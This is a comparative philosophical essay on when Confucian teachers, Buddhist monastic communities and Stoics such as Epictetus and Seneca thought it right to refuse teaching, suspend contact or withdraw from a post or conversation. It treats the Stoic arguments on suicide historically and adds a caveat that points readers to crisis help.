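In *Analects* 15.8, Confucius says that failing to speak with someone worth speaking with wastes the person, that speaking with someone not worth speaking with wastes words, and that the wise avoid both mistakes. This is more demanding than a rule that only warns against wasting words, which would reward people for giving up early. But Confucius offers no way to tell the two kinds of person apart.

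Confucius's own practice suggests that he cared more about not wasting people than about not wasting words. In Eno's (2015) translation of *The Analects of Confucius*, the people of Hu Village were "difficult to talk with", and his disciples had doubts when he gave an interview to a young man from there. He told them that he approved of the young man's effort to improve himself, not of his past. He also said that if even a bumpkin asked him a question, he would tap at both ends of it until he had exhausted it.

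Mencius offered a test in *Li Lou I*. He said it is impossible to speak with people who do violence to themselves, and impossible to do anything with people who throw themselves away. The first attack propriety and right whenever they talk, while the second say they themselves cannot live by humaneness and right. He lamented both, comparing them to people who leave a comfortable house empty and abandon a straight road.

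People in either group may be polite. The first group is hopeless because its members reject the standards that any moral criticism would appeal to. Their own statements show this, and are more reliable evidence than a speaker's guess about whether one more attempt would help. Mencius did not let advisers make that guess about their rulers. In the same part of the book, he says that a minister who declares his ruler incapable of good is like a thief.

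Mencius did not apply the test strictly. King Xuan of Qi pleaded that he was too fond of wealth to govern humanely, which sounds much like throwing oneself away. Mencius answered that an ancient ruler had also been fond of wealth and had made sure his people had some too. He apparently treated the king's first plea of inability as an excuse he could still argue against.

Xunzi gave the most practical advice on hostile speakers, in a chapter that D. C. Lau translated as *Encouragement to Learning* (2010). The chapter begins with images of learning as a kind of submission, in which wood becomes straight by submitting to the plumb-line and metal becomes sharp on the whetstone. Later in it, Xunzi says not to argue with anyone who has a contentious air. One should receive people who come in the proper way and avoid those who don't. How much to tell them depends on their bearing:

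- If the person's manners are respectful, one can discuss the direction in which the Way (the right way to live) lies.
- If his speech is also agreeable, one can discuss its principles.
- If his expression shows that he is taking it in, one can discuss its furthest reaches.

Xunzi wrote elsewhere that a gentleman must argue for what he believes. He was also willing to try again with a contentious man, who might be in a better mood later. Confucius mentions people with whom one cannot speak, but Xunzi mentions people with whom one cannot *yet* speak, and he considers it a fault to hold back once they are ready.

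Xunzi's test, which judges people by their bearing, favours the polite. Duke Zhuang of Lu, who answered Craftsman Qing mildly and ignored him, would have done well on it. Duke Mu of Qin would have failed it when he sent Jian Shu his insult, although he, unlike Duke Zhuang, later admitted his mistake. The test also works against anyone who is angry for a good reason.

### Refusing a pupil

Confucius described himself as unflagging in teaching others, but in *Analects* 7.8 he sets conditions. He doesn't enlighten a pupil who isn't struggling to understand, or supply words to one who isn't struggling to express himself. If he holds up one corner of a square and the pupil can't come back with the other three, he doesn't repeat the lesson. The first two conditions make it fairly clear that he cares about effort, though the last alone would penalise slow pupils. He withholds only the repetition,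 so a pupil who goes away and works at the first corner can presumably return.

Mencius recommended that fathers not teach their own sons. A father has to correct his son, and when correction fails he gets angry. The son then notices that his father doesn't live up to his own lessons, and the two become estranged. Mencius said that in antiquity, men taught each other's sons. This way, a father gives up the role of teacher to protect his more important role as a parent, and his son still gets an education.

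Mencius was usually generous with strangers. In *Mencius* 7B30 a man at his lodging in Teng (or, in another reading, Mencius himself) says that Mencius did not chase after those who left or turn away those who came, provided they came with the right attitude. *Mencius* 7A43 shows what this condition meant. Teng Geng, whom commentators identify as a younger brother of the ruler of Teng, came to study and seemed to deserve courtesy, but Mencius would not answer his questions. He told another disciple that he never answered people who presumed on their rank, talent, age, past services or old acquaintance, and that Teng Geng was guilty of two of these. Nothing suggests that Teng Geng was abusive. Zhu Xi quotes the explanation that a person who presumes on something cannot give his whole mind to learning. By this explanation, Mencius refused because teaching Teng Geng would have been futile.

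Mencius also claimed that refusing to teach someone could do him good. In 6B16 he says that there are many ways to teach, and that not deigning to teach someone is one of them. Zhu Xi adds the condition that the refusal must move the person to go away and examine himself. The gentleman examines himself in the same way when someone insults him. A conceited pupil may manage this if he has some capacity for self-criticism, but someone who blames everybody else will conclude that Mencius looked down on him.

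The standard example is Confucius's refusal to see Ru Bei in *Analects* 17.20. In a bilingual edition of the text, Ru Bei wanted to see Confucius, who declined, saying he was ill. As the messenger went out the door with this reply, Confucius took up his zither and sang so that Ru Bei would hear him.

Confucius refuses to meet Ru Bei, pleading illness, but sings so that Ru Bei will know the illness is an excuse. Otherwise Ru Bei would have expected to visit the next week and learned nothing. The excuse still matters because it gives him something to tell other people. Mencius similarly avoided a summons from the king of Qi by pleading illness, then went out on a visit the next day. Confucius never tells Ru Bei what he did wrong, but leaves him to work it out, like the student in *Analects* 7.8 who is shown one corner and must find the other three.

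The *Analects* doesn't say why Confucius refused to see Ru Bei, so readers have had to guess at the offence for centuries. *Ritual Integrity and the Art of Indirect Teaching*, a popular commentary, gives a traditional guess, that Ru Bei breached the protocol for a scholar's first visit. Ru Bei may have had to guess as well, although he knew how he had behaved.

According to the *Book of Rites*, Duke Ai of Lu once sent Ru Bei to Confucius to learn the funeral rites for an officer, and the rites were written down as a result. Nobody knows whether these lessons came before or after Confucius refused to see him. If they came after, the refusal left Ru Bei free to return, and he did. If they came before, Confucius was turning away a man he had already taught.

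## Buddhist monastic rules on refusing to teach and suspending contact

Early Buddhist communities had rules about when a monk must refuse to teach, who may decide to break off contact with someone, and how that person can restore it. The rules are part of the *Vinaya*, the code of discipline for Buddhist monks and nuns. The version in Pali, the scriptural language of the Theravada school, attributes them to the Buddha and usually describes the incident that led him to make each one. These stories may not be historical, but they show what the compilers thought the rules were for.

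### Rules against teaching the disrespectful

Sixteen minor training rules, Sekhiya 57 to 72, forbid a monk to teach the Dhamma (the Buddha's teaching) to people in certain postures or with certain equipment. Horner (2014) translates a list of them in *Vinaya Pitaka (4)*. The monk must not teach someone who is holding a sunshade, staff, knife or weapon, wearing shoes or sandals, riding in a vehicle, on a bed, lolling, or covering his head. The last five rules forbid teaching a listener who has a seat while the monk is on the ground, sits higher than the monk, sits while the monk stands, walks in front of him, or walks on the path while the monk walks beside it.

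The rule against teaching someone who is holding a sunshade originally had no exceptions. According to Dhamma.gift's *Bhikkhu Vibhaṅga*, an online translation of the Vinaya's explanation of the monks' rules, scrupulous monks refused to teach sick people who were holding sunshades. Laypeople complained, and the Buddha exempted the sick. A monk who breaks the rule commits an offence only if he acts "out of disrespect", meaning his own disrespect, not the listener's. He commits no offence if he didn't notice the sunshade, if he is ill himself, or if there is danger.

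The rules cover only teaching, so a monk can presumably still greet the man with the sunshade, give him directions, or ask him to put it down. This refusal is among the mildest forms of withdrawal, and the listener can usually end it in a few seconds.

Rule 69, against teaching from a low seat to someone on a high one, comes with a fable. In the *Bhikkhu Vibhaṅga* version, a low-caste man's pregnant wife craves mangoes out of season and says she will die without them. The king has a mango tree that always bears fruit, so the man climbs it to steal some and hides there. The king then sits by the tree on a high seat to learn the Vedas, the brahmins' sacred texts, from his counsellor, who sits on a low one. The thief reflects that all three are behaving badly, and falls out of the tree. He tells the other two that neither understands what is good. The counsellor replies that he has been eating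 the finest rice with meat curry. The thief curses wealth gained that way and urges him to leave and become a wanderer.

In the fable, the teacher is at least as much to blame as the king, because he puts up with the low seat for the sake of the food. A monk, who lives on laypeople's gifts, faces the same temptation.

### What the rules protect

The rules might protect the monk, the teaching or the listener. They do little for the monk, who is the only person who can break them. The rules against teaching someone who is holding a knife or other weapon may have kept monks safe, but the exception for danger presumably allows a monk to teach an armed man when refusing would be risky.

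There is better evidence that the rules protect the teaching. *Respect*, a chapter of a modern handbook on the monastic code, explains that junior monks normally bow to senior ones and leave them the best seats. But a junior monk explaining the Dhamma may sit as high as a senior listener or higher, "out of respect for the Dhamma".

The same chapter also argues that people must respect their teachers to learn from them, especially monks, who learn mostly through personal contact with their teachers and very little from books. If so, teaching a disrespectful person is futile, and he loses little when a monk refuses. That would explain why the sick are exempt, since their posture doesn't reveal their attitude.

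But posture is weak evidence of attitude in healthy people too. Like Xunzi's advice to judge people by their bearing, the rules favour listeners who know the right manners. *Protocols*, the handbook's next chapter, says of a related set of etiquette rules that a monk who departs from them because times and culture have changed is not being disrespectful and incurs no penalty. The same reasoning would allow a monk to teach listeners who have kept their shoes on.

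### Who is fit to talk with

The *Anguttara Nikaya*, a collection of discourses arranged by number, has a test that relies less on manners. In Dhamma.gift's *Bases of Talk*, the Buddha explains that one can tell whether a person is fit to talk with by how he deals with a question. He is unfit if he fails in any of these ways:

- He gives the wrong kind of answer. Some questions need a categorical answer, some need a distinction, some need a question in return, and some should be set aside. The ancient commentary's example of the last kind is whether the soul is the same as the body.
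- He does not stand firm on his own position and the opposing one, or on the procedure of the discussion.
- He answers evasively, changes the subject, and shows anger, hatred and bitterness.
- He crushes or ridicules the questioner and seizes on small mistakes.

Unlike Confucius, the Buddha offers a way to tell who is worth talking with, which is to ask them a question and listen to the answer. He adds that the purpose of talk is to free the mind, and that someone who does not listen lacks something needed for this. The reason not to talk with such a person is that it would be futile. Anger also counts against a person, but the Buddha mentions it together with evasion and changing the subject, which suggests that he saw it as a sign that the discussion had broken down.

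Some failures are temporary. The commentary's example of ignoring procedure is asking a monk a question while he is collecting alms or eating. The questioner only has to come back when the monk is in his day quarters and ask permission first.

The test applies to the monk as well, so a monk who wins an argument through mockery is himself unfit to talk with. In the closing verses, the Buddha tells a wise person not to look for faults, and to approve of what the other person says well without attacking what he says badly.

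### Insults

The Buddha did not treat insults as a reason to stop teaching someone. In the discourse *Insult*, a brahmin known as Akkosaka ("Insulter") Bharadvaja comes to curse the Buddha, furious that a member of his clan has become a monk. The Buddha asks whether he ever serves food to guests, and whose it is if they don't accept it. The brahmin says it is still his. The Buddha replies that he does not accept the insults, so they still belong to the brahmin, and that anyone who answers an insult with an insult shares a meal with the person who offered it.

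The brahmin takes this for a curse and says the Buddha gets angry after all. The Buddha answers with verses about staying calm for the good of both people. The brahmin then asks to become a monk and eventually becomes an *arahant*, a fully awakened person. The Buddha withdrew from the exchange of insults but continued the conversation. The brahmin was abusive, but he had answered the question about guests directly, so in that respect he was still fit to talk with.

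A perfected teacher may be a poor model for an ordinary monk, who can be hurt or lose his temper, but the Vinaya also describes an ordinary monk who walked out over an insult. *Disciplinary Transactions*, the same handbook's chapter on formal penalties, translates the story. Sudhamma lived in a monastery belonging to a householder named Citta, who always consulted him before inviting monks to a meal. When Citta invited some eminent elders without asking him first, Sudhamma refused three invitations to join them. He came to inspect the food anyway and remarked that only a sesame sweet was missing, using a name for it that was apparently a mild insult. Citta compared him to the chick of a hen and a crow, which could neither caw nor crow properly.

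Sudhamma said three times that Citta was reviling him and that he was leaving. Citta denied reviling him and offered to go on supporting him. Sudhamma took his complaint to the Buddha, who rebuked him for insulting Citta and had the community send him back to ask for Citta's forgiveness.

A monk under this penalty takes a companion with him to ask the householder's forgiveness. If the householder refuses, the companion asks as well, and eventually asks in the name of the whole community. If that fails too, the monk confesses his offence to the companion where the householder can see and hear him. Once the monk has kept the penalty's other restrictions, the community may then lift it, even if the householder never forgives him.

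### Penalties as instruction

Buddhist monastic communities have a series of penalties for monks. Censure takes away privileges, such as training novices. Suspension, the most severe, bars other monks from sharing teaching or goods with the offender. *Disciplinary Transactions* describes these penalties as a way of teaching offenders rather than as retribution.

The chapter's main evidence is a discourse in which a monk named Bhaddali asks why the community presses some offenders and not others. The Buddha answers that the monks draw out the investigation if an offender is evasive and angry, even if he has committed few offences, but settle it quickly if he cooperates, even if he has committed many. If an offender has only a little faith and affection left, they don't press him, in case he loses that too. The Buddha compares the monks to the relatives of a one-eyed man, who protect his remaining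 eye.

The same conduct can therefore justify withdrawing from one monk but not from another. The chapter concedes that this is not necessarily fair by the standards of retributive justice. This also gives the community wide discretion, which communities in the Vinaya sometimes abuse. When a monk named Kassapagotta stopped looking after some visiting monks once they had settled in, they suspended him for refusing to see this as an offence. In Vesali, monks who were taking money from laypeople penalised a monk named Yasa after he told the laypeople it was wrong.

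Both men appealed. Kassapagotta went to the Buddha, while Yasa, who lived after the Buddha's death, gathered a group of respected elders. According to the chapter, a monk whom a community has wrongly ostracised never counted as ostracised.

### Dismissing a pupil

*The Great Khandhaka*, the first chapter of the Vinaya's *Mahavagga*, contains the rules on dismissing a pupil. A new monk trains under a preceptor, a senior monk who looks after him and whom he serves in return. The preceptor should dismiss a pupil who has little affection for him and little faith, sense of shame, respect or spiritual development. He can do this without a vote of the community, by telling the pupil not to come back or by making his meaning clear with a gesture.

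The pupil must then ask for forgiveness, and the preceptor commits an offence if he refuses it. In the story behind this rule, some preceptors would not forgive their pupils, and the pupils left the order or joined other sects. A preceptor also commits an offence if he dismisses a pupil who behaves well, or keeps one he ought to dismiss.

Mencius turned Teng Geng away without telling him how he might return, but a Buddhist pupil who is turned away knows that he can return by apologising. The drawback is that the preceptor has to forgive him even if the apology is insincere. According to *Respect*, a pupil may also leave if he feels that his mentor does not have his best interests in mind.

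### Overturning the bowl

*Overturning the bowl* is a formal act by which a monastic community stops accepting gifts from a layperson who has wronged it. Dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka* contains the original case. Vaddha, a Licchavi layman, was a friend of two monks who had a grudge against another monk, Dabba. The two monks ignored Vaddha's greeting three times, then complained that he did not care how badly Dabba had treated them. They persuaded him to tell the Buddha that Dabba had raped his wife.

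The Buddha questioned Dabba in front of the assembled monks. Dabba said that he could not recall having had sex since he was born, even in a dream. The Buddha then told the community to overturn the bowl against Vaddha, and listed eight grounds for doing this to a layperson:

- trying to stop monks from receiving gifts
- trying to harm monks
- trying to make monks lose their place of residence
- abusing and reviling monks
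- causing division among monks
- disparaging the Buddha
- disparaging his teaching
- disparaging the monastic community

According to the ancient commentary, any one of these is enough, although the text could mean that all eight must apply. A competent monk puts the motion to the community, and those who agree stay silent. The layperson need not be present. In Vaddha's case, the Buddha's attendant, Ananda, went to tell him the next morning, and Vaddha fainted. He then went with his family to the Buddha, his clothes and hair wet, and admitted his mistake. The Buddha forgave him and told the community to turn the bowl upright.

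To have contact restored, the layperson changes his conduct, comes to the monks respectfully, and asks three times. The Vinaya requires him to stop disparaging the Buddha, the teaching and the community, but in Dhamma.gift's *Almsbowl*, a discourse with the same eight grounds, he must praise them. The Vinaya's condition is easier to defend because it requires him only to stop doing wrong, while the discourse also requires him to express a belief.

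The fourth ground looks like an exception to the Buddha's practice of putting up with insults, though a monk who has been offended cannot overturn the bowl on his own. The community has to agree, and it may decide to do nothing. The monks also have some reason to be cautious, because they lose the household's food.

Vaddha's case has flaws as a trial, though. The community acted against him without first asking how he came to make the accusation, and the passage mentions no penalty for the two monks who put him up to it.

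### The boycotts in Burma

Burmese monks have overturned the bowl against their government. On 8 August 1990, the second anniversary of a democracy uprising, more than 7,000 monks and novices walked through Mandalay collecting alms. *The Almsbowl Remains Overturned*, an account by the campaign group Buddhist Relief Mission, reports that soldiers opened fire and killed two monks and two students. The monks' union in Mandalay then declared a boycott. According to the Asian Legal Resource Centre's *The alms bowl and the duty to defy*, the government crushed the boycott by detaining and disrobing thousands of monks and raiding hundreds of monasteries.

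The second boycott followed a steep rise in fuel prices in August 2007. Monks joined the protests, and on 5 September the authorities used violence against them in the town of Pakokku and then would not apologise. On 14 September a monks' alliance announced that all monks would refuse alms from officials of the military government and their supporters, as Human Rights Watch reports. "Overturning the bowl" is normally a figure of speech, but a note to *Almsbowl* describes monks walking through the streets with their bowls upside down. Five years later some monks insisted the boycott was still in effect, according to KCUR's *Will Reforms End Myanmar Monks' Spiritual Strike?* (2012).

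Soldiers who shoot monks clearly meet the second of the eight grounds. The boycott of "supporters" is harder to justify, because a person can support a government without personally doing any of the eight things.

Buddhists give to monks partly to earn merit for future lives, so when monks refuse a layperson's gifts, that person loses a chance to earn it. The refusal therefore puts pressure only on people who want the merit. *The Burmese Alms-Boycott* (Kovan, 2012) places the conflict within the religious life that believing Buddhists share, and the boycott makes little sense outside it. Vaddha fainted and apologised, but the generals sent troops to the monasteries. The monks still had a reason to refuse the generals' gifts even if the generals never changed, because accepting them would have helped the government look pious, which is a form of complicity.

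### Silence as the gravest measure

In *To Kesin the Horsetrainer*, the Buddha describes ceasing to correct someone as a kind of killing. A trainer named Kesi tells him that he trains horses gently, harshly, or with a mixture of the two. He kills any horse that responds to none of these, so that it will not disgrace his line of teachers. The Buddha says that he trains people in the same way, gently by describing good conduct and its results, harshly by describing bad conduct and its results, such as rebirth in hell, and in the mixed way by describing both. If none of this works, he says, "then I kill him", meaning that he stops correcting the person.

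Kesi is shocked, because a Buddha may not take life. The Buddha explains that in his discipline, being destroyed means that he and his observant fellow monks no longer consider the person worth speaking to or admonishing. Tan reads the killing figuratively, because someone who cannot be trained will gain neither wisdom nor liberation.

On this view, a teacher must try every method he has before he stops speaking, and must recognise how much harm he does by stopping. That harm depends on how much the teaching is worth, and the Buddha's followers valued it above everything else. Mencius could call refusing to teach one of his ways of teaching, but in Kesi's discourse the teacher goes silent only after every way of teaching has failed.

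The monk Channa is the best-known example of the measure, and he seems to have learned something from it. He thought he had a special bond with the Buddha because he had been with him when the Buddha gave up his life at home. In the commentary's story, Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Book VI. The Wise Man, Paṇḍita Vagga*, Channa reviles the Buddha's two chief disciples. When the Buddha admonishes him, he is quiet for a moment, then goes out and reviles them again. In another version, Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Elder Channa*, the Buddha tells the monks that they will not be able to teach Channa until after the Buddha's death.

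The community had already suspended Channa for refusing to recognise an offence. His conduct had also prompted a rule about monks who make themselves impossible to correct. As set out in Dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka*, the community presses such a monk to stop, with a motion and three announcements.

Shortly before he died, the Buddha imposed what he called the *brahma-punishment* on the monk Channa. Channa could say whatever he liked, but the other monks were not to speak to him, instruct him or admonish him. Ananda had to deliver the news, and he took about five hundred monks with him because Channa was fierce and rough. When Channa heard the penalty, he asked whether this wasn't the same as being killed, and fainted.

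*Disciplinary Transactions* summarises two accounts of what followed. In the first, Channa went off by himself, practised hard and became an arahant. When he asked Ananda to lift the penalty, Ananda told him that it had ended the moment he awakened. In the second, Channa asked other monks to instruct him and finally awakened on hearing a discourse from Ananda.

In the first account the shock and the solitude are enough, while in the second they only make Channa willing to learn, and somebody still has to teach him. The second account fits Kesi's discourse better because it doesn't present the silence itself as a successful method of teaching. It also means the monks answered Channa when he came to them, which a strict reading of the penalty would have forbidden.

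Channa's is only one case, and the Buddhists who preserved it had good reason to show the Buddha's last decisions turning out well. Channa also wanted to belong to the community, which is probably why he fainted. The penalty never became a regular procedure. It is the gravest measure but has the fewest safeguards, since the Vinaya gives communities no list of grounds for imposing it and no method of lifting it.

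### Leaving Kosambi

*The Quarrel at Kosambī*, a translation of the Vinaya's account, describes a dispute that led the Buddha to leave his own monks. It began when some monks suspended a learned colleague because he would not admit an offence. He gathered supporters, and the community split. The Buddha warned the monks who had imposed the suspension that suspending a learned and conscientious man could divide the community. He told the man's supporters that a monk in that position should confess, even if only because he trusts the others.

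The quarrel got worse. The Buddha told the monks to stop, and one of them politely suggested that he enjoy his meditation and leave the dispute to them. He tried again and got the same reply. He then told them a long story about a prince who could have killed the king who executed his parents. The prince spared him because his father, on the way to his death, had warned him not to bear vengeance for long or be quick to break with a friend. The Buddha told the monks a third time to stop, and they put him off again. He concluded that they were out of control and hard to convince, and he left.

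The monks had been civil to the Buddha throughout, so he left because trying further was futile. He left after three refusals, like a minister in the *Book of Rites*, although nothing in the story makes three a rule. He had also tried reasoning with each side separately, which gave him better evidence that he would fail than repeating the same order three times would have. The monks almost certainly understood why he was leaving, because he first stood among them and recited verses about their quarrel, in which he said that it is better to go alone than to keep company with a fool.

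In the forest, the Buddha reflected that he had lived unpleasantly among the Kosambi monks and was now at ease. A bull elephant that had left its own crowded herd brought him water. His peace of mind is a benefit of withdrawal separate from considerations of futility, insult, complicity and the good of the person left behind.

The Buddha's departure alone did not end the quarrel. The laypeople of Kosambi blamed the monks for driving him away, and stopped bowing to them and giving them alms. Only then did the monks travel to Savatthi, where the Buddha was staying, to settle the dispute. The suspended monk reviewed the teaching and the rules and decided that he had committed the offence after all. His supporters had him reinstated, and the two sides reunited.

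The Buddha had withdrawn his company and advice from the quarrelling monks, but when they arrived in Savatthi, he ordered that they be given lodgings and an equal share of any gifts, including food. He told a lay supporter to give to both sides and listen to both.

### When a monk should leave a place or a person

Discourse 17 of the *Majjhima Nikaya*, a collection of medium-length discourses, gives monks a general test for leaving. It considers whether a monk's practice is progressing where he lives, and whether he can easily get food, robes, lodging and medicine there:

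- If his practice is not progressing and supplies are scarce, he should leave that same day or night.
- If his practice is not progressing but supplies are plentiful, he should still leave, remembering that he did not become a monk for the sake of supplies.
- If his practice is progressing but supplies are scarce, he should stay.
- If his practice is progressing and supplies are plentiful, he should stay for life.

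Whether the monk should stay or leave depends only on whether he is making progress. Comfort affects only how soon he leaves or how long he stays. The counsellor in the mango fable would have failed this test, because he put up with the low seat for the rice and curry.

The Buddha applies the test first to a forest, then to villages, towns, cities and countries, and finally to a person on whom the monk depends. If the monk makes no progress with that person and can barely live, he may go without taking leave. He does not have to consider how his leaving will affect that person. This makes sense when a monk leaves a patron or a teacher, who can usually manage without him, but it is a poor guide for a teacher leaving a pupil, because the relationship exists for the pupil's progress.

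If the monk is making progress and has what he needs, he should stay with the person for life, even if the person tries to drive him away. A preceptor might therefore dismiss a pupil who ought to stay. Under the rules on dismissal, the pupil can then apologise, and the preceptor has to take him back.

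## Stoic views on leaving a life, a post or a conversation

The Stoics, a philosophical school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, seem to have no reason to walk away from an abusive person, because they held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. They classed everything else, including health, wealth, reputation and life itself, as "indifferent". In their view, people may reasonably prefer health to sickness or a good name to a bad one, but getting what they prefer doesn't make their lives better. In the History of Philosophy interview *David Sedley on Stoicism*, Sedley describes this as the belief that defined a Stoic.

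In the Stoic view, an insult is not an injury. Epictetus (c. AD 50–135), a former slave who taught in the Greek town of Nicopolis, told his students to revile a stone and see what they achieved. *The Discourses of Epictetus with Running Commentary* (Baker, 2025) quotes him as saying that a reviler gains nothing from a person who listens like a stone. In Book III of the *Discourses*, the record of his teaching (Standard Ebooks, online), he advises irritable people to practise putting up with abuse.

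Stoics wrote a great deal about when to leave a life, a post or a conversation. Most of their reasons have little to do with how other people treat the person leaving, and if abuse does no harm, it is hard to see how it could justify leaving.

### The party that breaks up

The Stoics' best-known discussion of leaving is about suicide. It is relevant here because they used the same images for leaving life as for leaving a dinner, but it is included as history and should not guide anyone in distress. Despair often passes, and it distorts the judgement the Stoics relied on. Anyone thinking about suicide should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust straight away.

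The Stoics called a departure supported by reason a *well-reasoned exit*. Commentators writing some eight centuries after Zeno preserve a comparison of life to a great party, which matches five ways a party breaks up with five reasons for an exit. *The Stoics' Five Reasons for Suicide*, a translation of one version, appears under the name of Chrysippus, the third head of the school, but one of his successors may have written the original.

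| How the party breaks up | The matching reason |
|---|---|
| Something urgent comes up, such as the arrival of a long-absent friend | An oracle commands someone to die to save their city |
| Revellers rush in shouting obscenities | Tyrants force a person to do shameful things or say forbidden ones |
| The meat is spoiled | A long and serious illness stops the soul from using the body |
| The food runs out | Poverty |
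| The guests are in a drunken stupor | Loss of reason |

The revellers end the party by being offensive, but the tyrants do something worse by making a person act shamefully. Insults aren't on the list of reasons, so a Stoic whom a tyrant mocked every day would have no ground for leaving. If the tyrant ordered him to denounce a friend, he might have the ground described earlier as complicity, because denouncing the friend would be a vice and so a real evil.

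Even a tyrant's order to do something shameful is a weaker reason to leave than it seems. Epictetus taught that nobody can compel another person's moral choice. If he was right, a person can always refuse the order and let the tyrant decide how to respond, so they have reason to disobey before they have reason to leave.

The commentators were also hostile to the Stoics. Delpierre (2017), in *Séparation de l'âme d'avec le corps et mort volontaire chez les Stoïciens*, shows that Elias, a sixth-century Platonist, reported the Stoic list of reasons for suicide in order to accuse the Stoics of misreading Plato. Plato had called philosophy a preparation for death. Elias took this to mean freeing the soul from bodily pleasures, and thought the Stoics had taken it literally. Another commentator, David, gives six reasons because he divides urgent business into private and public. Diogenes Laertius,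 who wrote his lives of the philosophers much earlier, does not mention tyrants and gives only two grounds: the good of one's country or friends, and extreme pain, mutilation or incurable disease.

Cicero reports the Stoic view that it is proper to depart from life when one has, or foresees, more things contrary to nature than in accordance with it. Pain and sickness are contrary to nature, so discomfort seems to be a sufficient reason. Protopapadakis, who quotes Cicero in *On rational suicide*, answers that such things count only when they get in the way of living virtuously. Delpierre interprets illness as a reason for departing in a similar way, since the body matters there only as the soul's instrument.

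Poverty doesn't fit this reading well. Epictetus owned very little and told a wealthy official that he was the richer of the two, so he can hardly have thought that poverty prevents virtue. The comparison also leaves out the other guests, who could share their food.

### The open door and the smoky room

Epictetus compared life to a house with a fire in it. He said he would stay if there was a moderate amount of smoke and go outside if there was too much, because the door is open. He was talking to students who worried about exile, poverty and powerful men, and he meant the image mainly to help them stay, since people who know they can leave are harder to threaten.

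Epictetus holds that people who are free to leave have no excuse for complaining if they stay. In *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, George Long's 1887 translation, he tells his students to be no more timid than children, who say they won't play any longer when a game stops pleasing them. He adds, "if you stay, do not complain".

Epictetus gives a stricter standard for leaving than personal taste, which is all the remark about children suggests when read alone. Just before the passage about smoke, he says that he obeys life's orders for as long as he can preserve "what is becoming and consistent". He illustrates this with a game from the Saturnalia, a Roman winter festival, in which the players draw lots for a king. When the king tells him to drink, sing or come to him, he obeys so as not to spoil the game. But he refuses when the king tells him to suppose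 that he is in a bad situation, because he won't accept a false belief about what is bad for him.

In the same passage, one man can't bear to dine with a host who describes every day how he fought in Moesia. Another would rather have the dinner and let him babble. Epictetus lets each man choose, and asks only that he not act as if burdened or wretched. This is probably the closest he comes to allowing someone to leave because of another person's bad manners. A Stoic may avoid a tiresome or rude host, as he would take the drier of two roads, but he can't claim that the host has injured him.

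Epictetus was far more reluctant to let people leave life. He imagines students eager to escape from tyrants, thieves and law courts, and tells them to wait until God releases them from service and to "depart not without reason" (translation reproduced in *Epictetus, Discourses 1.9.6*, 2021).

Scholars disagree about what this signal from God amounts to, a dispute Stephens (2014) describes in *Epictetus on Fearing Death*. J. M. Rist thinks that for Epictetus a suicide usually needs a command from God, and that Epictetus sometimes forgets this. Michael Seidler objects that the appeal to God "solves nothing at all", because a person still has to use reason to work out when God is calling. Stephens also thinks the decision is the person's own. If so, the signal does not protect someone whose reasoning has gone wrong, and that person needs help from other people.

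In Standard Ebooks' *Book II*, Epictetus recalls a friend who had resolved to die for no reason. When Epictetus visited and asked why, the friend said, "I have resolved," and argued that people ought to keep their resolutions. Epictetus replied that they ought to keep only sound ones. He asked why the friend wanted to deprive his friends of a companion and fellow citizen, and told him that he was destroying a man who had done no wrong. The friend changed his mind, though Epictetus says he was hard to persuade.

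### Leaving a post

Stoics expected capable men to serve the public. In *On Leisure*, the Roman Stoic Seneca (c. 4 BC–AD 65) contrasts Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, with Epicurus, the founder of a rival school. Epicurus said the wise man will keep out of politics unless something forces him in, while Zeno said he will take part unless something prevents him. Seneca says a man may stay out if the state is too corrupt to help, if he has too little influence, or if he is ill. Just as he would not put to sea in a battered ship, Seneca argues, he need not wear himself out where he can do no good.

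Seneca permits withdrawal when taking part would be futile, but he applies this to a whole state and doesn't require a man to have tried first. A Confucian minister who resigns, by contrast, has at least heard the ruler reject his advice.

The exception soon becomes very wide. Towards the end of the surviving text, Seneca considers which state a wise man could serve. He notes that Athens condemned Socrates, and he can find no state that would tolerate a wise man or that a wise man could tolerate. If every state is too corrupt, Zeno's rule never requires anyone to serve. Seneca compares this to praising sailing while forbidding people to sail on any sea that has storms.

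Seneca has a better defence of retirement. He argues that people ought to be useful to many others if they can, to a few if they can't, then to those closest to them, and failing that to themselves. They also belong to a commonwealth of all human beings, as well as to the city where they were born. Someone who leaves politics to think and write may do more for that larger commonwealth than he would in office. This argument justifies leaving a post only if the person goes on to do something useful.

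In *On Tranquillity of Mind*, Seneca is more reluctant to let people withdraw from public life. He criticises the philosopher Athenodorus for retreating too quickly. He accepts that a man must sometimes give way, but wants him to retreat gradually, like soldiers who withdraw with their standards and honour intact. A man who can't be a soldier can seek office. If he has to live as a private citizen, he can speak for others in court, and if his enemies silence him, he can still stand beside his fellow citizens. When even the forum is dangerous, he can be a good friend and a temperate guest in private houses.

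A man who follows this advice gives up only the role he can no longer perform, so he can't treat one setback as permission to abandon everybody. But he may keep finding small ways to be useful to a government he shouldn't serve at all.

Seneca's own career illustrates the risk. He advised the emperor Nero for years, and the historian Tacitus reports that people blamed him for the letter in which Nero justified killing his mother in AD 59. Seneca did not ask to retire until three years after the murder, when he also offered to return the wealth Nero had given him. Nero refused. Seneca then withdrew by degrees. He stopped receiving crowds of callers and rarely appeared in the city, pleading ill health or his studies.

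Epictetus admired the senator Helvidius Priscus for refusing to retreat. When the emperor Vespasian told him to stay away from the senate, Helvidius answered that the emperor could remove him, but that he had to attend as long as he was a member. Vespasian then told him to attend and say nothing. Helvidius agreed, provided that nobody asked for his opinion. Vespasian said he would have to ask, and Helvidius said he would then have to say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, Helvidius replied that he had never claimed to be immortal.

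Helvidius was willing to stay silent until silence conflicted with his office. He had no prospect of persuading Vespasian. When someone asked what good one man could do by defying an emperor, Epictetus compared Helvidius to the purple stripe on a senator's toga, meaning, as Stephens explains, that he was a fine example to others.

### Opponents who turn to stone

Epictetus was quicker to give up on a conversation. In *Discourses* 1.5, which Baker (2024) discusses earlier in the same commentary, he says it is hard to argue with someone who resists evident truths. He says a man trapped in an argument may harden into stone, either in his intellect, so that he won't assent to what is obvious, or in his sense of shame, so that he won't stop fighting. His example is a sceptic who says his senses can't tell him he is awake, because he has the same impression in dreams. Epictetus asks, "Can I argue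 with this man any longer?"

Arguing with the sceptic is futile, though nothing suggests that he was rude. As Baker points out, he can dismiss any difference between waking and dreaming as part of a dream. So besides counting failed attempts, a speaker can check whether the other person would accept anything as evidence against his view.

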